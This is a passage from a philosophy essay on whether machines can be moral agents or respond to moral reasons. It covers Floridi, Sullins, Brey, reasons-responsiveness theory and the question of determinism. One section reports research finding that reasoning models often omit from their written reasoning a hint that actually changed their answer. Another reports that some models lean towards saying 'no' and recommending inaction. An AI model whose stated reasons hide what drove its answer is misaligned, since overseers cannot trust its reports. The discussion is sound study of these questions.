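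Being able to sanction a machine doesn't show that it is a moral agent. Floridi himself says that re-engineering a machine doesn't punish it, any more than building higher banks punishes a river. People can repair or scrap a lift without thinking of it as a moral agent, just as they can build higher banks without thinking of the river as one. Floridi's idea of accountability can still help people work out whether the fault lies in how the machine chooses, in the user's instructions or in a broken sensor. Whether anyone could punish a machine in a fuller sense depends on what blame is for.

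### Sullins's three questions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but sets a more demanding test. He counts a robot as a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional and it is in a position of responsibility.

By autonomy he means only that nobody else is directly controlling the machine, so a robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own path is autonomous but a remote-controlled drone is not. He counts a robot's behaviour as intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it in terms of an intention to do good or harm. He considers a robot to be in a position of responsibility if people can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to someone. His example is a robot nurse that acts as though it believes it must care for its patient.

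Like other functionalists, Sullins accepts intentions and beliefs that are only apparent, as long as they guide what the machine does.

Bacteria and simple robots pass only the first question. The delivery robot also passes the first but fails the second, because the two route costs fully explain why it went around the square. A language-model agent might pass all three. If it were ordering an elderly man's medicines and contacted his doctor because two of them were dangerous together, most people would say it was trying to protect him and saw this as its job.

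The test is weak because its result depends on how much people know. If an engineer found another good explanation of the agent's behaviour, nobody would need to mention intentions to explain it, and the agent would stop being a moral agent although nothing about it had changed.

Sullins also grants much more than Floridi does to a machine that meets his criteria, since he says it would have rights as well as responsibilities. He didn't think any such machine existed in 2006. He thought people should treat less capable robots in police work and war rather like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the owners and operators.

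### Judging a system by how it selects

The most defensible version of the view doesn't need levels of abstraction, adaptability or apparent intentions. It is the claim that if something takes in information and selects acts that affect others, people can judge it by how it selects. (Integrated information theory is a theory of consciousness and a different subject.)

Judging how a system chooses is different from judging the outcome. The robot that goes through the square has about an 82 per cent chance of completing ten trips without a collision, and the robot that goes around has about a 99 per cent chance. On most days neither robot hits anyone, but the first robot still chooses worse. If the careful robot does hit someone, that alone doesn't show that it chose badly. People judge drivers the same way when they condemn a drunk who gets home safely.

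This claim excludes a falling branch or a patch of ice, because neither selects anything, but it can include systems that never learn. A fixed rule that rejected every loan applicant from one part of a city would be unfair even though it never adapted.

The thermostat is an awkward case for the view that any decision-making system can be morally assessed, because it takes in a temperature and selects "on" or "off". If it keeps a care home at 12 degrees, the residents suffer, so on this view people can judge it. But the judgement is hardly worth making, because the only thing to criticise is the setting, and that is really a criticism of the person who chose it.

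The same is largely true of the delivery robot and its collision penalty. It is much less true of a language-model agent, because nobody wrote down how it should reply to a particular customer whose husband has just died. People can learn something from assessing its reply that they couldn't learn from its developers' instructions. Morally assessing a machine is therefore most useful when its behavior is hard to trace to a person's decision.

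Stahl argues in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* that computers do not take in information in the sense that matters for ethics. He defines information as data with meaning, and he says computers process the data without capturing the meaning. On this definition, the delivery robot receives numbers from a camera but no information about pedestrians.

The general claim can survive Stahl's point if "information" just means data that affects what the system does. A loan program can be unfair to applicants without grasping what a loan is. But the point does limit which criticisms make sense, since it would be odd to say that the program despises them.

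### Whether the definition admits too much

Deborah Johnson would say that none of these machines act, because no desires or beliefs of their own cause what they do. Kenneth Himma, who also argues that moral agents must be conscious, says in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that they must know right from wrong. This requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. An email filter understands none of these. Himma adds that this requirement is why people don't punish someone whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they did.

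Defenders of the view can reply that Himma is describing whom it makes sense to blame, and Floridi already agrees that nobody should blame a filter. If someone attacks a stranger during a psychotic episode, the attack is still bad even if the attacker is not to blame. Johnson's objection is harder to answer this way, because she denies that there is an act to assess. But a machine can select badly even if the result is not an act.

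A better objection is that, on this view, "morally bad" means no more than "bad". Floridi imagines a commercial game that uses something like the matchbox machine as the player's opponent. He says the software behaves unethically if it still loses after enough practice, because the player wins too easily and the game might fail in the market. Most people would just say the software is bad at noughts and crosses, though they would see a moral problem if it secretly charged the player's bank card.

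The difference is that people judge software that loses by a standard of skill and software that secretly takes money by a standard of honesty. The view is more plausible if its defenders call an assessment moral only when the standard concerns how to treat others. They could then call an email filter faulty if it misplaces newsletters and unfair if it hides women's job applications.

### What the designer can see

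In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue against Floridi and Sanders by comparing two levels of abstraction, the user's view of a machine and the designer's. They describe a machine whose behaviour a table controls. If the machine can't modify the table, the designer can see how it differs from a human. They conclude that such a machine isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even if the machine can learn and modify the whole table.

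The matchbox machine is an agent to people who can't see its beads, but not to people who can. Floridi says the outside view is appropriate for software whose code is hidden from its users. A company could then make its software an accountable agent by keeping the code secret, and turn it back into a mere mechanism by publishing the code. This is a serious problem because accountability should not depend on whether a company publishes its code.

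Floridi replies that if a deeper description of how something works always showed that it wasn't an agent, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents at all. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that explaining a system's behaviour rules out agency, but it doesn't establish which level of abstraction we should use. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the level Floridi and Sanders choose is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality.

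The general claim avoids most of this trouble because it doesn't require adaptability. The user and the designer can both see that the robot selects routes, though the designer knows more about how it does so. Even the designer of a language model, who can read all the billions of numbers in it, usually can't tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

Morally assessing a machine doesn't excuse its designer. If a robot chooses dangerous routes, that is often the best evidence that somebody designed it badly.

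### Moral agents or moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, prefers to keep the standard meaning of "moral agent", which he thinks only rational adult humans now satisfy. He uses *moral factor* for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour. A police officer, a speed bump and a pothole are all moral factors because they can make drivers slow down. The speed bump is an intentional moral factor, because somebody built it to slow drivers, and the pothole is an accidental one.

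Brey mainly argues against a broader view than Floridi and Sanders's, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, on which even speed bumps and seat-belt warnings can be moral agents. But his argument is relevant to both views. He thinks that a good concept should bring out important features of things without hiding others. Calling a speed bump a moral agent hides an important difference, since people can argue with a person but can only alter or remove a speed bump.

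By this test, the delivery robot is only a moral factor, because nobody can persuade it to go around the square. The language-model agent is harder to classify, because people argue with it and it sometimes changes its plans as a result. Brey allows that some future systems may resemble human moral agents in their capacity for moral deliberation, but he expects them to lack other important features of human agents.

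"Moral factor" is a useful but very broad term. It covers both the robot and the pothole, although only the robot might have acted differently if the square had been more crowded. More precisely, the robot is a moral factor that selects its actions, and people can assess how it selects them.

Brey's concern is about responsibility as well as words. Floridi sees it as an advantage of his theory that people would no longer feel forced to find a responsible human. Brey holds that only humans bear responsibility when artefacts contribute to harm, and he wants to study the moral factors in a case partly to divide responsibility among the people involved. Brey has the better argument here. Responsibility may be harder to divide when many people built the software, but that doesn't mean there is less of it.

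### Assessment without blame

Much of the view is defensible if we distinguish assessing a system from blaming it. Someone who says that a robot chooses its routes badly can mean that it gives too little weight to people's injuries and that whoever controls it ought to change it, even if it has never hit anyone. Neither claim implies that the robot should have known better or that anyone it hits can fairly resent it.

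Meeting Floridi's three criteria and being able to cause harm does not make something a moral agent in the usual sense. The delivery robot could meet all three by learning its own collision penalty, and it would still not treat anyone's injury as a reason to take another route.

### Functional criteria for language models

Floridi considered whether sixteen rules from the 1992 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, made sense for artificial agents. The rules included avoiding harm, being honest and respecting confidentiality. He thought they all did, except perhaps the rule about improving public understanding of computing.

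Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes criteria specifically for language models, to determine when one behaves well enough to be trusted with decisions that matter morally. He assumes that these systems are not moral agents, says that they simulate moral agency, and thinks that culpability probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. Brophy and Floridi could therefore agree about how well a system behaves and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

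Brophy argues that older criteria suited programs that followed explicit rules, because people could trace each decision back to a rule. Nobody can do that with a language model, so most of his ten criteria concern how the system behaves:

- *Moral concordance*: its conduct consistently fits widely accepted moral principles.
- *Context sensitivity*: it notices what matters morally in a particular situation and adjusts to it.
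- *Normative integrity*: it stays faithful to a set of values and resists biases from its training data.
- *Metaethical awareness*: it respects the fact that people hold different moral views.
- *System resilience*: it keeps behaving well when people try to make it misbehave.
- *Corrigibility*: it adapts when people correct it.
- *Partial transparency*: it gives people some useful insight into its reasoning.
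- *Functional autonomy*: it can work independently within ethical limits.
- *Moral imagination*: it can go beyond the moral ideas in its training data.
- *Trustworthiness*: people can rely on it, which depends on several of the other criteria.

Brophy illustrates the criteria with invented dilemmas for a driverless public bus, and his supplementary material gives answers from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. These answers show how well a model can discuss what a bus should do, but not whether a bus under its control would do it. He acknowledges that many of the criteria are hard to measure in the real world and that current tools can't guarantee moral competence.

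An older proposal, the Moral Turing Test, relies on conversation alone. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested in 2000 that a machine should count as a moral agent if people who question it about morality do no better than chance at telling it from a human. Stahl used this test in 2004 to show where computers fell short. The test is much less useful now that language models can discuss morality fluently.

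Brophy notes that a language model often constructs its explanation after making the decision, so the explanation may not reflect how it decided. He would still accept an explanation that is intelligible and morally sound, because people can publicly assess a justification whatever process produced it. This is a reasonable way to assess the justification, but it is too generous as a way to assess how the system decides. For example, a self-driving bus could pass a waiting passenger because it was running late, then give a different, excellent reason for not stopping.

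It would be better to test the choices directly, for example by putting a passenger in a wheelchair at the bus stop and seeing whether the bus waits longer.

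## Responding to moral reasons

Putting a passenger who uses a wheelchair at the bus stop tests the bus by changing one morally relevant fact and keeping everything else the same. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility around tests of this form. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they say that people control an act in the way responsibility requires if the process behind it responds to reasons. They had people in mind, but the test works on anything that makes choices.

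### Holding the mechanism fixed

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. An agent has *regulative control* over an act if she could really have done something else. She has *guidance control* if the act comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process in her that actually produced the act, such as deliberation or habit. They think responsibility requires only guidance control. Whether the mechanism is her *own* depends on her history and on how she sees herself, and this condition matters most for machines whose goals came from someone else.

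An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why some reasons-responsive theories of moral responsibility test the mechanism behind an action and not the whole person. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Normally, he would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked. But a demon, Jerry Garcia, will make him carry on with the banjo if he shows any sign of stopping, so Zappa can't stop, whatever Hendrix says. The demon never has to intervene, so it plays no part in producing the music. The process that actually moved Zappa responds to reasons, because without the demon it would lead him to pick up the guitar when Hendrix asked.

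*Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require it to be regular, meaning that the agent must recognise good reasons to act differently in a range of possible situations that form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons must be moral. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a $50 concert ticket but would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If she would have seen no problem with a price of $6 million, and nothing explains the difference, she isn't responsible for buying the ticket, because her grasp of prices is too erratic.

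*Reactivity* is the ability to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into action. Here Fischer and Ravizza ask for much less: only one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. This lets them blame weak-willed people. If a man has another drink before driving home, knowing he shouldn't, but would have put the glass down if his boss had walked in, then on their view he could also have put it down because of the danger.

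### An addict, a toddler and a delivery robot

Suppose an addict steals the rent money from her sister's purse to buy drugs. To apply the test, we keep her craving and her way of deciding the same and change her reasons. If she would leave the money alone with a police officer in the room, her way of deciding can react to a reason, and Fischer and Ravizza would count it as able to react to her sister's need for the rent as well. If she also sees that need as a reason not to take the money, she has guidance control and can be responsible for the theft. An addict who would steal no matter what reasons she had against it does not have guidance control.

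In Harry Frankfurt's older theory, whether an addict takes the drug freely depends instead on whether she wants to have the desire that moves her. On his view, a willing addict takes it freely even though she couldn't resist it, but an unwilling addict doesn't.

Many people will find Fischer and Ravizza's verdict too harsh. The philosopher Alfred Mele makes this objection with the example of Fred, an agoraphobe who hasn't left his house for ten years but would run out if it caught fire. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, accepts that the original theory makes Fred responsible for staying indoors, and says he is open to requiring more reactivity. Reasons would then fall into "spheres of responsiveness", and reacting to something as extreme as a raging fire would not necessarily show enough responsiveness. He admits that the borders of the spheres may be hard to draw.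 Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend the theory so that responsibility comes in degrees, which suits addiction better than a single cut-off. An addict who would stop only for a police officer could then be less responsible than a thief who would have stopped if the sister had asked him.

A toddler pulling a cat's tail would let go for a biscuit, and may let go when her father says no, but it is much less clear that she would let go because the cat is in pain. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, holds that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She suggests that having moral concepts plausibly includes being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. Eating soup with your fingers at a formal dinner is wrong only because people have adopted a rule against it, but hurting the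 cat would be wrong whatever the rules were. A toddler who knows both only as things that make her father frown is responding to his frown rather than to the reasons behind the norms. She recognises more of those reasons as she grows up, so the test correctly implies that children become moral agents gradually.

At first, the delivery robot does surprisingly well at responding to moral reasons. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that nothing in the control condition rules out artificial systems in principle. People recognize that a swimmer needs help by seeing waving arms and hearing yelling, not through a special sense. A machine can detect the same signs and call a lifeguard.

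When the collision weight is 500, the robot goes through the square, because that route costs 70 and the way round costs 75.5. If the square gets busier and the risk of a collision doubles to 0.04, the route through it costs 80 and the robot goes round. The mechanism stays the same, but the robot changes its route when the danger to people increases. It would do so for any similar increase, so the pattern is completely regular.

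But the robot responds to the chance of a collision and not to how badly one would hurt someone, which it has no way to represent. If the risk goes back to 0.02 and the square fills with patients from a hip clinic, the route through still totals 70 and the robot takes it. An engineer could raise the weight, but that would replace the mechanism rather than give it a reason, and the test holds the mechanism fixed.

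### A blind spot for one person's pain

A better robot might recognise nearly every kind of injury as a reason to go round and miss just one. Todd and Tognazzini use a similar human case against Fischer and Ravizza. Tony slaps a woman to amuse his friend. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise hers. His receptivity seems regular enough because he recognises so many other reasons, and he is reactive because he would hold back from slapping someone else. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that he is responsible for the slap, although he couldn't recognise the reason against it.

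Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange gap makes Tony's pattern of recognition unintelligible. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping anyone else either, including people whose pain he recognises.

Todd and Tognazzini look for a way to fix this problem. It is hard to believe that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all. This is more plausible for reasons of the same type, since a friend who sees why he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim can presumably see why he shouldn't have broken one to Jill. But that doesn't help with a man who recognises every reason except those that come from people's pain. Todd and Tognazzini then consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the specific reason that counted against what he did.

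This requirement matters for machines because their abilities are often very uneven. A system that responds well to many moral considerations may still have been unable to recognise a particular one that it ignored.

### Noticing, counting and changing course

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities, which makes it easier to say where a system goes wrong:

- *Sensitivity*: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation as morally relevant.
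- *Recognition*: taking those features as reasons, that is, as considerations that count for or against doing something.
- *Control*: changing the decision accordingly, and being such that the decision would have been different if the reasons had been.

She illustrates them with a choice much like the robot's. Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer path where nobody gets hurt. If he is sensitive, the possible injury stands out to him as morally significant. If he recognises moral reasons, he also treats it as a reason against taking the quick path.

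People can have either capacity without the other. Someone who finds faces hard to read may know that pain counts against an act and still fail to notice that a person is in pain. A torturer notices pain accurately but doesn't count it against what he is doing. Semler illustrates control with a person who has to divide money between two people and should change her decision if she learns that one of them stole from the other.

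Semler calls the third capacity "regulative control", Fischer's term for actually being able to do otherwise. She uses it to mean only that the agent would decide differently if different reasons were salient, which a deterministic program could do. She also argues that none of the three capacities requires consciousness. The philosopher Carissa Véliz disagrees because she thinks a moral agent has to feel the pull of reasons.

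### Hills's six abilities

Someone might show all three capacities just by following a good rulebook. Semler therefore adds moral understanding, which involves grasping why the reasons count, and borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. In Hills's notation, p is a moral conclusion, q is the reason p is true, and p′ and q′ are a similar but not identical conclusion and reason.

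Take a courier who keeps leaving parcels on the ramp at the entrance to a block of flats. Let p be "it is wrong to leave parcels on the ramp" and q be "people in wheelchairs then can't get in". Let p′ be "it is wrong to park a scooter in front of the lift" and q′ be "people who can't climb stairs then can't get to their flats". If the courier understands why p is true, he can do the following:

1. *Follow an explanation of why p.* When a resident explains the problem with the ramp, he can see how her point bears on what he did.
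2. *Explain why p in his own words.* He can tell a new colleague, without repeating the resident's sentence.
3. *Conclude p from q.* If he hears only that the parcels keep wheelchair users out, he works out for himself that he shouldn't leave them there.
4. *Conclude p′ from q′.* If he hears that a parked scooter is stopping people from getting to the lift, he concludes that parking there is wrong, although nobody has mentioned scooters to him before.
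5. *Give q when told p.* If he hears only that it is wrong to leave parcels on the ramp, he gives the access problem as the reason, and not that the parcels might get wet.
6. *Give q′ when told p′.* If he hears only that it is wrong to park by the lift, he can say why.

A courier who had only memorised "no parcels on ramps" would obey the rule but fail in the scooter case. The abilities involving p′ and q′ are the most informative because they require him to apply the reason to a case he hasn't learned.

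Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's list is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be simply the ability to know right from wrong, which people often have without being able to explain their judgments. Semler reports that she criticizes accounts like Hills's for confusing having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. A courier who always clears the ramp but is too shy to explain why might do badly on half of the list.

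The opposite mistake is more likely with language models. Four of the six abilities in Hills's test consist of following or giving explanations, which these models do best, so a model could pass most of the test in conversation before it had acted.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that Jim is somebody's property and that a good boy would report him. When men come looking for runaways, Huck keeps them away by pretending that the man on his raft is his father, who has smallpox. Huck thinks he has done wrong, but most readers think he acted admirably.

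The philosopher Nomy Arpaly agrees with the readers. She calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia", according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. *Akrasia* is weakness of will, in which someone fails to do what he judges right. Huck does the right thing because he fails in this way. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arpaly holds that praise depends on the quality of a person's will and on whether she responds to the right sorts of reasons. Huck responds to Jim as a person, whatever he believes he ought to do. On Arpaly's view, an agent can act for the right reasons without judging that the act is right.

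Arpaly also discusses people who do the right thing but don't deserve admiration for it. *Moral Worth* opens with Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who goes through a phase of sewing clothes for the poor and feeding tramps in her kitchen. Flaubert describes her as indulging in charity, and he doesn't admire her.

Some philosophers resist this reading of Huck. They hold that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right, and Huck doesn't help Jim for that reason. Others say that sympathy got the better of his morals, or that he deserves neither blame nor praise. The test with the mechanism held fixed gives Arpaly some support. Huck would presumably have handed over a stolen canoe, though he regards both the canoe and Jim as somebody's property. Something about Jim made the difference, and it was the kind of thing that makes helping him right.

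Huck has the concept of wrongness and applies it badly, whereas the toddler may not have it yet, so his case doesn't show that moral concepts are unnecessary. It does show that a person's stated verdict can be poor evidence of which reasons move them. A chatbot that gives the correct verdict every time might be Huck's opposite, with excellent principles that have little influence on what it does.

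### What language models notice

Language models are in one way easier to test than people. Researchers can't put an adult back into the same situation with one fact changed, but they can give a model the same story hundreds of times and change a single sentence. In tests of this kind, the trained model is the mechanism and the facts in the story are the reasons.

Fluent answers alone are weak evidence that a machine responds to moral reasons. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text that merely resembles what minds produce, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that machines may still have some psychological capacities, and that each capacity needs its own evidence.

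*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Semler's capacities separately. It scored six leading models, professional philosophers and people without training on whether they could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise when they needed more information. In the first experiment, which used the sort of short ethical story common in such research, the models generally did better than the untrained people. In the second, which used new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

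In most moral stories, the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. A story that mentions a frail pedestrian, a deadline and a short cut contains little else, so a model only has to connect them. A real courier has to find such facts among thousands of others. The second experiment is much closer to the courier's situation, and it suggests that these models were better at reasoning about morally relevant features than at finding them.

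### Rewording the question

A system that responds to moral reasons should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg repeated earlier experiments in which models chose between two options in a moral dilemma. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" considerably changed the answers. They concluded that the earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold.

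In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models were more inclined than the people to recommend doing nothing.

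A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while the people did not. Suppose a nurse asks such a model whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and it says no. If she then asks whether she should keep quiet about it, the model may say no again, even though the facts are the same.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

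Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning is accurate, it should show which considerations the model responded to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. In these cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

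These weren't moral questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to explain their answers to moral ones more accurately, so Brophy's worry about explanations made up afterwards seems justified. The models' explanations are therefore poor evidence for the abilities on Hills's list that involve giving reasons, at least when the question is what led the model to its answer.

This doesn't show that the models fail to respond to reasons. Huck would also give a false account of his conduct, attributing it to being a bad boy.

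### Measuring moral competence

Chiu and colleagues (2025) try to grade models' reasoning as well as their verdicts with *MoReBench*, a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria listing the considerations that good answers should include or avoid. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*, so moral reasoning doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability.

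*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. One difficulty it describes is the "facsimile problem", in which a model may just be imitating moral reasoning from its training data.

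Some researchers propose testing a model with cases that it is unlikely to have met and in which imitation would mislead it. In one, a man donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A good answer might discuss what it would mean for the child to have the same man as biological father and grandfather. A model that was matching surface features might object that this is incest, which it isn't.

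This experiment tests Hills's fourth ability, since the model has to draw the right conclusion from a new reason. It is also more useful than the Moral Turing Test because a model can't pass it by sounding like a thoughtful person, though it still tests only what a model writes.

### An absent capacity or a badly exercised one

The failures described above have two possible explanations. The models may not respond to moral reasons at all, and may only produce text that usually resembles the text of people who do. Or they may respond to moral reasons, but unreliably.

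People are unreliable too, which supports the second explanation. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgements at least as much as it influenced other people's. We don't conclude from this that philosophers can't respond to moral reasons. People also have the bias towards doing nothing that Cheung and colleagues found in their models, though it was stronger in the models.

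The tendency to say no is harder to excuse than reluctance to act. A person who is too reluctant to act at least gives too much weight to a distinction that is relevant in many moral theories, the one between doing harm and allowing it. Whether a question calls for a yes or a no isn't relevant in any of them. Saying no both to reporting the mistake and to keeping quiet about it is like refusing a ticket at $5 million and accepting it at $6 million, and Fischer and Ravizza would say that the pattern isn't understandable. On the questions where a model does this, it isn't receptive to the reasons.

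The same model may still be receptive in other cases, just as Tony can be responsible for slapping other people. Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. The biases may therefore have hidden an ability the model already had. But a developer who retrains the model changes the mechanism, as the engineer does when she raises the robot's collision weight, so a better result after retraining would not show that the earlier model could have done better.

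A more revealing test would leave the model unchanged and show it both of its answers to the nurse. A person who saw that she had contradicted herself would normally go back to the facts, such as how serious the mistake was and whether a patient was still at risk. If the model does the same, and settles on the same answer whichever version comes first, it can recognise the reasons but exercised that ability badly before. If it just follows the latest message, the inconsistency reflects more than a badly exercised ability.

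On the present evidence, the models in these studies had an uneven capacity to respond to moral reasons. They did well when someone had already picked out the relevant facts, but much less well when they had to find those facts themselves or when the wording favored a different answer than the facts did. They had less of this capacity than an ordinary adult but more than the delivery robot, because a story about hip patients in a square would very probably change a language model's advice even if no engineer had thought of hip patients. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

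These studies provide the least evidence about reactivity, because the models in them only answered questions. A person who always gives good advice but never follows it recognises reasons without reacting to them. To find out whether an AI agent is like that, researchers would have to compare its advice with what it does when acting rightly would make it harder to finish a task.

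## Whether being determined rules out responsibility, for machines and for humans

Suppose that an AI agent acted on the moral reasons it recognised, even when that made its task harder. Many people would still deny that it could be responsible for anything, because a machine only does what its program makes it do. The same objection applies to a language model. Most of the relevant numbers are set by training and not written by hand, but together with the input they still determine the result.

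The usual reply is that a human being only does what her brain and her history make her do. Laid out in steps, it looks like this:

1. The objection excludes machines from responsibility because earlier causes fix what they do.
2. If that excludes machines, it excludes anything whose conduct earlier causes fix.
3. If determinism is true, earlier causes fix everything that human beings do.
4. So if determinism is true, the objection excludes human beings too.

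This shows only that people can't use the objection from determinism against machines and exempt humans. It doesn't show that a machine could be responsible, since someone can accept the conclusion and decide that nobody is.

A critic might reject the second premise and say that responsibility depends on which causes determine the conduct, for instance whether an engineer chose the machine's goals. That objection is serious, but it is about design and would be just as strong if determinism were false.

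The third premise applies only if determinism is true, and determinism may well be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) notes that some people think quantum physics has refuted it, though this remains controversial. But even if determinism is false, that wouldn't separate people from machines. A developer could connect a language model to a device that counts radioactive decays and use the counts to pick its words. If decay is a matter of chance, the past would no longer fix what the model writes, but nobody would think this made the model responsible.

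So anyone who thinks human freedom depends on determinism being false has to add something to chance. Libertarians, who hold that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, have traditionally added a special power to start changes in the world without being caused to do so. If people have that power and machines don't, that would be a real difference between them. But the difference would then depend on the power and not on chance alone, and we would need evidence that a brain has the power and a computer couldn't.

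### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism would rule out free will is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes from his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. It isn't up to us what happened before we were born or what the laws are. Therefore the consequences of these things, including what we do now, aren't up to us.

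In the case of the woman who shoved the man in the park, let H be a complete description of the world in 1800, L the laws of nature, and P the fact that she shoved him. N in front of a fact means that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it.

1. N(H): nobody has a choice about how things were in 1800.
2. N(L): nobody has a choice about the laws.
3. If determinism is true, H and L together entail P.
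4. So N(P): nobody, including her, had a choice about the shove.

The fourth line relies on the principle that if nobody has a choice about certain facts, nobody has a choice about what follows from them. This seems correct in ordinary cases. For example, nobody has a choice about the moon's mass or orbit, so nobody has a choice about the tides they produce.

Peter van Inwagen's argument that determinism rules out free will relies on rules implying that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about what they together entail. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson gave a counterexample in which a coin stays in someone's pocket all day. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because nobody can make a fair toss come out heads, and the same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about the fact that it landed neither way, since she could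 have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed his definition of having no choice to avoid it, so the argument survived in a repaired form.

David Lewis, who thought that free will and determinism are compatible, objected to a different step in the argument. He would say that the woman could have held back, and that if she had, the laws would have been very slightly different. This doesn't give her the power to break a law of nature, because some small event in her brain would already have gone differently, and nothing she did would itself have broken a law. Incompatibilists tend to find this ability strange, while compatibilists tend to think it is all that "she could have held back" ever meant.

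The argument doesn't depend on the agent having a brain. If P is the fact that the delivery robot drove through the square, the same four lines lead to the conclusion that the robot had no choice about it. If the argument succeeds and determinism is true, neither the robot nor the woman had a choice about what they did.

An incompatibilist could try a local version of the argument, in which H is just the robot's program and sensor readings. This would apply to the robot even in an undetermined world, where it might not apply to the woman. But the cable to the decay counter would defeat it without making the robot a better candidate for blame.

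A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* lists responses to the apparent conflict between determinism and free will. Hard determinists accept that determinism is true and that nobody has free will. Libertarians deny determinism. Compatibilists can argue, as Lewis did, that a person whose acts have sufficient causes could still have acted otherwise, or that free will does not require this ability.

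### Whether responsibility requires alternatives

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Harry Frankfurt (1969) argues against what he calls the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are not morally responsible for what they did if they could not have acted differently. Many later stories, including the one about Zappa and the banjo, come from his argument.

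Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks that he is then hardly responsible for the act. In another version, the threat would have been enough to make Jones give in, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks that this Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, since a threat excuses only a person who acts because of it.

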